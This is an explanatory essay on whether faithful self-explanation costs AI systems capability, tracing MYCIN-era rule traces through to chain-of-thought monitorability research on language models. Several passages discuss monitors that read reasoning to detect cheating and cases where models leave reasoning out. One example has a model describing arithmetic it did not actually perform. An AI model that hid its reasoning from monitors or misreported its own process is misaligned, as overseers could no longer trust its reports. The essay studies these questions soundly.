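# Does faithful self-explanation limit what AI systems can do? Evidence from expert systems and language models

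## What is faithful self-explanation, and what would a capability tax be?

A self-explanation is an AI system's account of how it reached an answer. It is faithful if it matches what actually produced the answer. In the 1970s and 1980s, the systems in question were mostly expert systems, which gave specialist advice using knowledge that human experts had helped write down, often as if-then rules. Today they are mostly language models, which learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it and can then answer questions, write code and carry out tasks.

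An expert system could show its user the rules it had applied. A language model contains no list of rules to show, but it can offer a chain of thought, the intermediate text it writes before its answer. In an example from *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It will typically write that it needs the third side, use the Pythagorean theorem to get 13 cm, and add the three sides to get 30 cm. These steps read like an explanation, but they are one only if the model used them to reach its answer.

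Does a demand for truthful, readable explanations make a system worse at its job, or dearer to run? Researchers have offered two answers.

On one view, having to explain itself limits what a system can do. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) argues that the most accurate descriptions of a complex system are hard for people to read, and that readable ones often fail to predict what the system will do. A system restricted to methods a reader can follow may have to give up others that work. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a case of this at OpenAI. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the grader rewarded only correct answers to grade-school maths problems,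 the model became very accurate, but its solutions became hard for people to check. When the reward also favoured checkable solutions, the solutions stayed readable, but the model ended up less accurate. The paper calls this loss of accuracy a legibility tax.

On the other view, explanation is a by-product of reasoning well. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that models can do more when they write out their reasoning, and attribute this to the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. While a transformer computes one word, information moves in one direction through a fixed stack of layers, so a late result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out and reads it back in. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory. If the model needs the text anyway,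 explaining its reasoning takes almost no extra work.

As Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, the by-product argument shows only that a model must write out some of its reasoning on a hard problem. The model may still leave out important reasoning or use words in ways that depart from their ordinary meanings. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) explains why one might expect these problems. Training shapes the chain of thought to produce a well-rewarded answer, but a human or automated reader then uses it for a different purpose.

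Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested the by-product view directly. They trained two small models with rewards only for correct and properly formatted answers. During training, they measured how well a second model could use the chain of thought to detect things such as the influence of a planted hint. Most of the improvement came in the first 300 of 800 training steps. When the models trained on maths problems, the score (from 0 to 1) rose by 0.11 in that early phase and then fell by 0.04. Its correlation with task performance was weak, and was positive for some combinations of model and subject and negative for others. Training for correct answers can therefore sometimes make a model's reasoning easier to monitor, but not reliably as the model gets better at its task.

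### Faithful, legible, justified, monitorable

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several properties of an explanation as one.

Faithfulness concerns how an explanation relates to the computation behind the answer. The expert-system literature calls it fidelity. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) requires an explanation to accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning. Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions. Changing a stated step would change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated steps and not on an unstated cause. The explanation must include every critical cause. The reasoning must be sound by the standards of the field. Suppose someone inserts the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" into the triangle problem, and the model copies it and answers 32 cm without mentioning the hint. Every step before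 the last still looks fine, but the explanation omits what decided the answer.

Barez and colleagues call soundness "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason badly, but they also list it among conditions that are jointly necessary. It seems better to drop the soundness condition, since a truthful account of a mistake is still truthful. A faithful account also doesn't have to report every internal operation, only the causes that made a difference.

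Legibility is how well a reader can follow or check an explanation. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader would catch its errors, and they tested this by giving people 45 seconds to judge each solution. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask only whether the reader can follow the text, even if its reasoning is confused. By either definition, an explanation can be legible without being faithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's model Claude added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which is easy to follow but is not the calculation it had performed.

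An explanation can also be complete but too long for a person to follow. Gilpin and colleagues note that listing all of a neural network's parameters and operations explains it completely. For ResNet, a well-known image classifier, the list would include about 50 million parameters and about 10 billion operations for a single picture. Checking one operation a second would take more than 300 years.

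A justification, by contrast, explains why a step is correct. The triangle solution records that the model used the Pythagorean theorem, and a proof of the theorem would justify using it. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, could display the rule behind a conclusion but could not give the medical reason for the rule. A user could therefore have a faithful record of how MYCIN reached a conclusion and still not know whether to believe the conclusion.

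OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a test. This depends on the monitor as well as the system, so a monitor can fail even when the explanation it reads is faithful. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example, in which a small reasoning model looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal signal tied to one of the model's stated reasoning steps changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals, which suggests that the stated step had some part in the result. Yet a jury of three other models, given the reference answers, graded the analyses correctly only 42% of the time, while marking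 every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. The evidence of faithfulness is weak, since the effect on verdicts is right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the case illustrates the distinction between faithfulness and monitorability better than it proves it.

Emmons and colleagues observe that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because nobody can yet read a model's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Researchers instead measure legibility or monitorability, or test for particular kinds of unfaithfulness. A published "capability tax" is therefore usually the capability lost by improving one of these proxies, and the loss from faithfulness itself could be larger or smaller.

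### Two ways to measure the tax

A capability tax is the performance a system loses, or the extra resources it needs, because it must explain itself legibly and faithfully. The term is adapted from "performance tax", which Jan Leike's essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* defines as the capability a model loses when its developers align it, or train it to do what people intend. The essay measures this loss either in test scores or in the extra computing needed to recover the lost performance, and both measures can also be applied to explanation.

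Take equal resources first. The calculation needs three scores on the same test: a baseline score, from the system before some improvement; a free score, from the improved system with no duty to explain itself; and a constrained score, from the improved system with that duty. Then:

tax = (free score − constrained score) / (free score − baseline score)

In a hypothetical example, a model scores 40 before training, 80 after training for correct answers alone, and 70 after training for correct answers with faithful explanations. The tax is (80 − 70) / (80 − 40), or 25%. If the model had scored 70 before training, the same ten-point loss would be a tax of 100%, because requiring faithful explanations would have erased the whole gain. The tax is therefore measured as a share of the gain rather than in points lost.

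The tax is one minus the "performance gap recovered", a measure Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023 to estimate how much of a strong model's potential survives when a weaker model supervises its training. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines the measure as the gain achieved divided by the gain available. The tax is negative if explaining helps, and exceeds 100% if the constrained system does worse than the baseline. When the free score barely beats the baseline, the tax is close to meaningless because a small change in any score changes it greatly.

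At equal performance, the measure is a ratio:

computing ratio = computing the constrained system needs / computing the free system needs

Again with invented numbers, suppose a model gets 70% of a set of questions right while writing 2,000 words per question. If it has to explain itself faithfully, it needs 3,000 words per question to get the same score. That is 1.5 times as many words, a tax of 50%. We can compare word counts here because the model is the same both times. A smaller model uses less computation per word, so comparing different models requires measuring the computation itself. In Leike's essay, a model that always needs two attempts where one used to be enough has a tax of 100%.

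The two measures can differ greatly for the same system. When scores rise slowly with extra computing, recovering two lost points may take several times as much computing. If no amount of computing lets the constrained system catch up, the ratio does not exist and the tax can be measured only as lost score. How much tax is acceptable depends on the use. Leike's essay suggests that even 10% might be too much for a company selling access to a model in a competitive market, whereas a tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable for a model used for AI safety research.

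### Where the cost can arise

A duty to explain can cost something at four points in the life of a system.

- **The knowledge the system may use.** Moore and Paris insisted that explanations come from the same knowledge that solves the problem, because text that a programmer writes in advance drifts out of step as the system changes. The price of that rule is that knowledge nobody can put into words, such as a statistical pattern that predicts well for no known reason, may have to stay out.
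- **The way developers train it.** A reward for readable reasoning can compete with the reward for right answers, as it did for Kirchner and colleagues. It need not. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to make its chain of thought more informative about its output, and its performance on two standard tests held steady or improved.
- **The computing it spends on each answer.** A fuller account takes more words, and every word takes computing. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the price of running a smaller model for longer so that its reasoning is easier to monitor.
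- **The designs its builders give up.** Some experimental models do latent reasoning, which means that they carry intermediate results in internal numbers instead of written words. Korbak and colleagues want developers to weigh the loss of a monitorable chain of thought before they go ahead with such a design. A developer who declines one pays whatever it would have gained.

The capability tax from forgone designs is the hard one to measure. The unconstrained system may not exist yet, at least not at full size, so researchers have to estimate its score from small prototypes or guess. The tax can also change while the constrained system stays the same. For example, a ban on latent reasoning doesn't reduce capability while latent reasoning doesn't work, but it could reduce capability a great deal the year after latent reasoning starts working.

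Builders can often trade one of these taxes for another, for instance by using more computing per answer to make up for accuracy lost in training. Adding figures from separate studies would then count the same loss twice. Both formulas also leave out some taxes, such as researchers' time and delays to a product's release, which Leike's essay lists separately. The people who wrote explanatory knowledge into expert systems would have recognised both of these burdens.

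### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair measurement compares two systems that differ only in the explanation requirement. Both start from the same model, learn from the same data, take the same test and have the same amount of computing available, unless computing is what's being measured.

Comparing a model that writes a chain of thought with one that answers at once shows how much the model gains by thinking in words. This gain is easily mistaken for the capability tax. The free system in the formula does not have to explain itself, but it may still write thousands of words because writing helps it. On the by-product view, the tax could therefore be zero even if removing the chain of thought would greatly lower the score.

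Other mistakes are harder to see. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, repeated the legibility experiment with a small model on grade-school maths. The model scored 9.6% before training, 57.0% after training for correctness, and 22.3% after training for correct and checkable solutions. The formula gives a tax of 73%. But Kim and Lee point out that the constrained model had to write its proof without reasoning first, which could be another main cause of the drop. We therefore don't know how much of the 73% comes from making solutions checkable.

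Kim and Lee also tried splitting the work between two models. One solved the problem freely, and the other, the translator, rewrote the solution in checkable form. Together they scored 56.9%, solving one fewer of the 1,024 problems than the free solver alone, for a tax of about 0.2%. That comparison isn't quite even either, since the translator needs extra computing. More importantly, Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it reaches the same final answer as the solver. The translator can meet that standard with a proof unrelated to how the solver got there, much as Claude's explanation that it carried the 1 was unrelated to how it added 36 and 59.

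## How did rule-based systems explain their conclusions?

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN to advise physicians on infections. After a physician answered dozens of questions about a patient, the program listed the bacteria that were probably responsible and recommended drugs. It built its explanations from the same rules that produced its conclusions. This left little opportunity for it to describe one method while using another, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59.

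### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN held most of its medical knowledge in if-then rules, about 200 of them in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. One of them, RULE037, has four conditions:

- The organism is Gram-negative, a result of a standard laboratory staining test.
- It is rod-shaped.
- It is facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen.
- The patient did not catch the infection in hospital.

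If all four hold, the rule concludes with a strength of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). The infectious-disease specialist who supplied a rule also supplied its certainty factor. Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, sets out the arithmetic. MYCIN took the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions and multiplied it by the rule's own factor. Suppose MYCIN is certain of three of RULE037's conditions but only 0.8 sure that the organism is facultative. The rule then supports its conclusion with a strength of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If a second rule supports the same conclusion, MYCIN combines the two strengths, X and Y:

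combined certainty = X + Y(1 − X)

A second rule with a strength of 0.5 would raise the certainty from 0.64 to 0.82, half of the remaining distance to 1. A modified formula handled evidence against a conclusion. A condition was satisfied only if its certainty was above 0.2, a cutoff the builders chose by experiment.

Certainty factors became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems, according to *The Certainty-Factor Model*. However, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* shows that their original definition was inconsistent with the formulas MYCIN used to combine them. This is a problem for the soundness of MYCIN's reasoning, but it doesn't make the explanations unfaithful, because MYCIN printed the numbers it used.

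MYCIN chose which rules to try by backward chaining, which starts from a goal and works back to the facts needed to reach it. If the goal was to identify an organism, MYCIN retrieved every rule that could conclude something about its identity and checked each rule's conditions in turn. When a condition depended on a missing fact, finding that fact became a sub-goal with its own list of rules. If the fact was one that a laboratory would normally supply, such as the Gram stain, MYCIN asked the physician and tried to infer it only if the physician didn't know. For facts that called for judgement, it tried its rules first and asked only if they gave no answer.

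Almost every question therefore came from a particular rule that needed the answer, and MYCIN could explain the question by displaying that rule.

### From a debugging command to WHY and HOW

MYCIN's builders came to see explanation as a research goal only gradually. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, their retrospective, traces the goal to RULE, a debugging command added by Edward Shortliffe, whose dissertation described the system. The command displayed the rule under consideration in LISP, the programming language the team used for the rules. At their weekly meetings, the researchers recognised that an English version would give a physician at least a partial justification for the question MYCIN was asking.

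They produced the English with templates. In LISP, a condition about the Gram stain looks like this:

`(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)`

SAME is a function that compares a recorded value with a required one, and CNTXT stands for whatever the rule is about, in this case an organism. Every function and medical attribute had a stock phrase, often with blanks. One function's phrase was "the (2) associated with (1) is known". To translate a condition that used this function, the program filled the second blank with "list of likely pathogens" and the first with another phrase, "the portal of entry of *", replacing the asterisk with "the organism". Shortliffe calls the resulting English "somewhat stilted".

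The method took little work because the rules drew on a library of only 60 functions. Anyone who built a new rule from existing parts got its translation automatically. An earlier version of RULE037 that Shortliffe printed has no condition about hospitals. When the team added that condition to the LISP, it appeared in the English too, without anyone revising an explanation. MYCIN's rule translations thus avoided the drift that worried Moore and Paris.

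In 1973, MYCIN could explain itself only by translating the current rule. An essay that year by Gorry, a researcher at MIT, helped persuade the team to do more. The RULE command couldn't show why MYCIN was trying the rule. Randall Davis replaced it with WHY, which could follow the reasoning up to the main goal, and added HOW, which followed it down. He did this work as part of his thesis project, TEIRESIAS, a program that also helped medical experts find and fix faults in MYCIN's rules.

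### A question about a hospital infection

WHY and HOW relied on a record called the history tree, which MYCIN built during a consultation. Each point in the tree was a goal, along with the rules MYCIN had tried and the questions it had asked to reach that goal. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, give an example, part of which looks like this:

- **Goal: the identity of ORGANISM-1**
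  - RULE009 needed the organism's Gram stain, so MYCIN asked question 11.
  - RULE003 needed the organism's category.
    - **Sub-goal: the category of ORGANISM-1**
      - RULE037 needed to know whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN had no rules for working this out, so it asked question 15.

In the published dialogue, the user types WHY instead of answering MYCIN's question 15. Because "why" could mean several things, MYCIN first restates the request as a question about why it matters whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. It then moves up one level in the tree to give the reason for the question, which is to help determine the organism's category. Below this it prints RULE037, with the conditions grouped by whether they have been established. MYCIN has already established that the organism is Gram-negative (numbered 1.1), rod-shaped (1.2) and facultative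 (1.3). The condition about the hospital (1.4) is still open.

The user types WHY again, which now means "why does the category matter?" MYCIN moves up another level and prints that the category is needed to determine the organism's identity, along with RULE003, which compares the organism with the known members of its category. The translation is faithful to the rule, but a physician might not have understood it, because "air conformation" refers to two separate properties, the organism's need for oxygen and the pattern in which its cells grow.

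Next the user types HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. This moves down the tree, from a condition to its source. MYCIN answers that RULE027 gave evidence of 0.8 that the organism is facultative and 0.2 that it is anaerobic (able to grow without oxygen). The user then types HOW 1.1 to ask about the Gram stain. MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers to question 11. This branch ends there because the fact came from the user.

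MYCIN displays RULE037's conclusion with "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)", but RULE027 gave one of the rule's conditions a certainty of only 0.8. RULE037 can therefore add at most 0.64 to the case for Enterobacteriaceae, as calculated above, which is only "suggestive" on MYCIN's scale of phrases. Both displays are accurate, but the user has to combine them to learn how strong the conclusion would be.

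A user could keep typing WHY to reach the top of the tree. In *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, van Melle gives an example that starts with the question of whether a laboratory had added an enzyme to a blood culture. Typing WHY three times leads first to whether the organism was a contaminant, then to whether it was causing significant disease, and then to which organisms needed treatment.

Some of these steps were trivial, such as a rule concluding that a Gram-positive rod belongs to the category of Gram-positive rods. Davis therefore let users choose how much of the reasoning each answer covered. "WHY 4" covered about four-tenths of the distance to the main goal, and EXPLAIN filled in the skipped steps. TEIRESIAS measured distance by giving each rule a length of −log(certainty factor). A rule that was true by definition had a certainty factor of 1 and so a length of zero, while less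 certain rules were longer. This measure let users adjust the level of detail, but Davis concedes in *Explanation* (1980), his chapter on TEIRESIAS, that it has no formal justification and ignores what the user already knows.

Users could also type questions in English, during or after a consultation. MYCIN matched their words against a dictionary of about 1,400 entries and about 50 sentence patterns, then passed the question to a "specialist", a routine for answering that type of question. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, for instance, MYCIN searched for every rule that could have concluded streptococcus and found only RULE033. The history tree showed that MYCIN had never tried this rule, because it applies to round bacteria and the organism was a rod. MYCIN could explain why it had not reached a conclusion, which it could not have done from a list of successful steps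 alone.

### Why the trace was faithful

MYCIN's interpreter, the part that ran the rules, made the record as it worked. Each time it tried a rule, it logged whether the rule succeeded and, if not, which condition had failed. The rule shown on the screen was a translation of the code the interpreter executed. Van Melle explains that each rule was executable LISP, and that running it took little more than LISP's standard function for evaluating code. Even when a user asked about a rule still under consideration, TEIRESIAS examined the code that MYCIN was about to run.

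MYCIN's trace was faithful by construction, so researchers didn't have to test whether the stated rule had influenced the answer, as they must with a language model's chain of thought. If an expert edited a condition in RULE037, both what MYCIN did and what it displayed changed.

Davis also made accuracy the first design goal, ahead of comprehensibility and ease of use. *Explanation* describes a temptation to "dress things up just a bit" and hide MYCIN's less impressive behaviour from physicians. Davis resisted it because a tool that hid such behaviour would be no good for finding errors.

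A demonstration in the same chapter shows an expert using the trace to find the cause of an error. Davis removed a rule from MYCIN and ran a consultation about a patient with a blood infection. MYCIN listed two possible organisms, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, and the expert told TEIRESIAS that the second should not be there. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, which applied only when the organism's category was unknown. The expert used HOW to ask why the category was unknown. TEIRESIAS showed that two rules about the category had failed, one because it required a hospital-acquired infection, which this patient didn't have. The expert concluded that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category, and began to enter a new rule.

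An unfaithful explanation would probably have led the expert to look for the fault in the wrong place. But the example was staged, with a single missing rule, so it doesn't show how often experts could find faults that nobody had planted.

### Where the guarantee stopped

The guarantee covered the rules but not the interpreter. Programmers wrote their own understanding of the interpreter into the specialists, and Scott and colleagues did not try to have the explanation program read the interpreter's code. For example, the specialist that explained why MYCIN had not reached a conclusion contained hand-written knowledge of what can stop a rule from succeeding. When a user asked how MYCIN would establish a fact later in the consultation, special-purpose code simulated what the interpreter would do.

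As a result, almost any change to the way MYCIN chose and ran its rules required a matching change to the explanation routines. If a programmer forgot that change, MYCIN could display every rule correctly but wrongly explain why it had tried one rule and not another.

Some of MYCIN's behaviour also came from outside the rules:

- **Choosing drugs.** MYCIN tried to cover all the likely organisms with few drugs and few side effects. Much of this process was complex LISP code that TEIRESIAS could not explain.
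- **Opening questions.** Physicians were annoyed when basic questions did not come first, so MYCIN asked some of them automatically, before any rule needed the answers. Davis had to write a special reply for a user who typed WHY at one of these questions. It stated that the fact was a standard one to ask for and gave examples of how MYCIN might use it.
- **The order of conditions.** Experts and programmers sometimes arranged a rule's conditions so that MYCIN would look into certain facts first. The display preserved the order, but MYCIN held no record of the reason for it.

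The team did extend MYCIN's explanations to some of this material. Clancey worked on moving the drug-selection procedure into rules so that MYCIN could explain it, and other members adapted the code for calculating doses to produce explanations too. Clancey later made the more basic criticism that even a complete trace of the rules omitted the knowledge behind them.

Davis thought that replaying a program's steps would explain them only if the steps already made sense to the user. MYCIN's rules were likely to meet this condition, since they came from specialists trying to write down their own reasoning. A program that diagnosed disease by calculating probabilities would not, because even a faithful display of its arithmetic would not resemble a physician's reasoning. Davis concluded that the wish for explanations "strongly constrains the methodology chosen", and that builders could not give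 a finished system the ability to explain itself. MYCIN's capability tax therefore came more from the methods its builders had to avoid than from the computing needed to print a rule.

### What the explanations were for

Looking back, MYCIN's builders listed five overlapping purposes for explanation in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*:

- **Understanding.** Builders and users need to know what knowledge a system contains and how it is reasoning.
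- **Debugging.** Builders add knowledge a little at a time and need to find mistakes as they go.
- **Education.** People who learn something from a system are likely to use it again.
- **Acceptance.** Potential users and managers who find the reasoning sensible in test cases are more likely to trust it in new ones.
- **Persuasion.** Physicians are legally and morally responsible for acting on advice, so they need to see why it is right, and sometimes need convincing.

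Debugging requires a faithful explanation, as Davis saw, but persuasion does not, because a plausible story may convince a physician whether or not it describes what the program did. MYCIN's builders produced a faithful trace partly because they first built it for debugging and only later offered it to physicians.

The scheme spread well beyond medicine through EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without the medical knowledge. EMYCIN was a shell, a ready-made program to which developers could add rules on their own subject, and it kept MYCIN's explanation features almost unchanged. Gevarter (1987), in *The Nature and Evaluation of Commercial Expert System Building Tools*, calls it the prototype for virtually all the commercial shells that reasoned backward from a goal. Among these, ES Environment was an improved version of EMYCIN for IBM mainframes, and Personal Consultant+ brought EMYCIN's backward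 reasoning to personal computers. When a user asked why a shell needed some information, the shell often quoted the rule that called for it, as MYCIN had done.

Tong, in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System*, likewise reports that almost all commercial shells adopted MYCIN's way of explaining its reasoning on a particular case. To explain the rules themselves, however, most displayed text that a developer had written in advance and attached to each rule. That text could be easier to read than MYCIN's stilted translations, but it brought back the risk that an explanation would no longer match its rule.

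## What did a faithful rule trace leave out?

One of MYCIN's rules was not to prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under 8. William Clancey joined the project in January 1975 and by April had written an essay called "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what every word in the rule meant but not why the rule was correct. He also wondered whether a program that didn't understand the rule could really be reasoning.

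Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, fills in the missing steps:

tetracycline in a child → the drug builds up in growing bones → the teeth discolour → this is an undesirable change → don't prescribe it

MYCIN held only the two ends of this chain, so its display of the rule was faithful. But a physician who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it. If a child has an infection that might be fatal, treating it may matter more than avoiding blackened teeth. MYCIN lacked the reason for the rule, so it had no basis for making that exception.

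One difficulty with adding the missing steps to the rule is knowing where to stop, since a full account of tetracycline soon involves the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey observes that people are usually satisfied once an explanation reaches an idea they already accept, for example, that nobody wants black teeth.

The experts themselves may never have reasoned through these steps. When Clancey's team asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not describing conscious reasoning. The chain is therefore a justification, and presenting it as steps MYCIN had taken would have misdescribed the program's reasoning.

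Even a false justification can be useful. Low sugar in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. Medical students learned this rule by picturing bacteria eating the sugar. Biologists have discredited that explanation, but it still helps students remember the rule.

### What GUIDON exposed

Clancey built GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He was surprised to find how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student. The job had seemed to need little new research, because the rules came from experts and MYCIN could already explain how it used them. Unlike a physician who consults MYCIN for advice about one patient, a student has to solve the next case alone, and so needs to know why the rules hold and why an expert would use one before another.

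MYCIN often had no good reason for the order of its questions. In one consultation, it asked whether the patient lived in a crowded environment and then whether the patient had a recent history of alcoholism. There was no plan behind this order. MYCIN tried all the rules that bore on a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which the team had entered them. The question about crowding came first because it came from RULE533, while the one about alcoholism came from RULE535. A student who was told this would have a completely faithful explanation of the order but would learn nothing about medicine from it.

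Where the experts did have reasons, Clancey sorted the missing knowledge into three kinds. One rule, for example, links steroid drugs to *E. coli* as a cause of bacterial meningitis. Its *support* is that steroids weaken the immune system, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Its *structure* is how its concepts fit together. Bacterial meningitis is a kind of meningitis, and taking steroids is one of several things that weaken a patient's defences. MYCIN's rules did not even state that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The *strategy* is the physician's plan for when to consider the rule, such as checking for weakened defences to decide whether to look beyond the usual causes.

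### How the order of conditions hid a strategy

RULE535, the rule about alcoholism, has five conditions:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five conditions hold, there is weak evidence for two kinds of bacteria. The order of the conditions mattered because MYCIN checked them from top to bottom and tried to establish each one before moving on. Swapping the last two would produce a logically equivalent rule, but MYCIN might then ask whether a five-year-old was an alcoholic. The age condition is there to prevent that question.

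The first and third conditions contain a diagnostic strategy. They make MYCIN establish that the patient has meningitis, and then that it is bacterial, before considering which bacteria are responsible. Physicians often work from general categories to specific ones too, and a teacher would want to point this out. But MYCIN printed all five conditions in the same form and didn't indicate that only the fifth was evidence for particular bacteria.

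Clancey wrote a program that removed rule conditions that only set the context or screened out questions. This left one condition in the vast majority of rules, and the program related that condition to the usual course of an infection. For RULE535, it explained that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and also weakens the patient's defences.

The gaps affected maintainers as well as students. In an earlier version titled *The Epistemology of A Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) reports that people who had not written the rules found them difficult to modify. They could see each condition but not its purpose. Some terms had also changed meaning. "Significant" came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a laboratory culture. MYCIN still gave good advice, but readers could no longer tell from a trace containing the word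 exactly what MYCIN had established.

### NEOMYCIN: making the strategy explicit

Clancey and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new system, NEOMYCIN. They took the strategy out of the medical rules and wrote it separately, as tasks and metarules. A task is a general goal, such as testing a hypothesis. A metarule is a rule for choosing the next step in a task, such as asking a question, applying a medical rule or starting another task. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, count 30 tasks and 74 metarules, none of which mentions medicine.

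One metarule, for example, has the program look for information that describes a recent finding in more detail. In a sample consultation, a patient called Mary has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. NEOMYCIN's medical knowledge lists severity as a characteristic of headaches, so the program asks how severe Mary's headache is. It also records the task, the metarule and the finding.

When the user types WHY, NEOMYCIN looks up this record and replies that it is trying to characterise the information it has just received, and that severity is a characterising feature of headaches. If the user types ABSTRACT, it gives the same reason without mentioning headaches. Later, when explaining a question about fever, it replies that it is trying to decide whether Mary has an infection, and that fever is strongly associated with infection. MYCIN could have displayed the rule that needed the answer, but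 not the general method that led to it.

These explanations are faithful for the same reason that MYCIN's were, because the metarules in the explanation are the ones that direct the consultation. But Hasling and colleagues found that NEOMYCIN could not adequately explain actions buried in ordinary program code, so they rewrote two of MYCIN's basic functions, for acquiring data and applying rules, as tasks and metarules. The builders had also moved the unexplained ordering up a level, since NEOMYCIN still could not explain why its metarules came in a particular order.

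The NEOMYCIN team also spent many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to recover what each condition was for. Making strategy explicit can increase the information a program needs to run. Clancey's example is a metarule for asking a general question before a specific one. To explain when this is a good idea, the builders might replace the metarule with the underlying conditions, such as that the physician is in a hurry and the specific finding is rare. The program would then need information on how common each finding is and whether the physician is in a hurry. It might also fail to ask the general question first in other situations where that would have helped.

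NEOMYCIN's metarules did not justify the medical rules. Clancey argued that making the program reason through the causes of disease, so that a faithful trace would contain the justification, would often make diagnosis worse. A physician can seldom confirm each step by which an organism entered and spread through the body, and often infers the route from the diagnosis. Someone who always worked through the full chain of causes would solve ordinary cases inefficiently. Clancey therefore recommended storing the justifications alongside the rules, even though the two would partly overlap. This avoids a loss of performance, but someone has to write the justifications as well as the rules.

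### XPLAIN: recording why the program was written that way

At MIT, William Swartout studied the problem from the programmer's side, using the Digitalis Therapy Advisor. This program recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. An earlier version produced explanations by translating its code into English. If a physician asked why it needed the blood calcium level, it displayed that it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium as a step towards beginning therapy, but it could not give the medical reason that calcium mattered.

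Some of the program's other explanations included too much. Its account of how it had allowed for an underactive thyroid was faithful to the code, but three of the four actions it listed were record-keeping, such as adding the condition to a list. The fourth set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, which showed only indirectly that the program would lower the dose.

Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, compares the missing reasons to the purpose of baking powder in a recipe. A cook can follow the recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. Similarly, the programmer needs the medical reasons to write the program, but the program can run without them. Swartout's solution was XPLAIN, a system in which another program wrote the advisor and recorded how it did so.

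XPLAIN started with two kinds of knowledge. The domain model held medical facts, such as that low potassium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm and that too much digitalis can do the same. The domain principles described how to use such facts. One of them had three parts:

- **Goal:** Anticipate whether a drug will be toxic.
- **Rationale:** A finding can cause a dangerous change that more of the drug can also cause.
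- **Method:** If the patient has the finding, reduce the dose. Otherwise, maintain it.

The automatic programmer began with the goal of administering digitalis and divided it into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating toxicity, it searched the domain model for facts that fitted the rationale and found low potassium and high calcium. It made a copy of the method for each, then kept dividing the goals until it reached basic operations the computer could carry out. It saved the resulting tree of goals, which Swartout calls the refinement structure.

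When a user asked why the new advisor needed the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN found the principle that had put this step in the program. It explained that low potassium and digitalis can disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way, so the program lowers the digitalis dose if potassium is low. If the user then asked about calcium, it gave a shorter answer noting the similarity to potassium. XPLAIN could also leave record-keeping out of its explanations, because its principles marked which steps mattered medically.

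XPLAIN's builders had to settle details that a human programmer might have handled without comment. For instance, if a patient has both low potassium and high calcium, the principle alone doesn't determine whether to reduce the dose once or twice. For digitalis, the dose should be reduced twice, and XPLAIN needed further knowledge to write code that reduced it twice.

Swartout first planned to write the design records by hand because he feared that automatic programming would be too hard. He later conjectured that once a system knew enough to explain a program properly, having it write the program was not much harder. XPLAIN was not a strong test of this conjecture. It reproduced major portions of the old advisor, but Swartout set aside several hard problems in automatic programming, such as choosing between possible implementations and recovering from dead ends.

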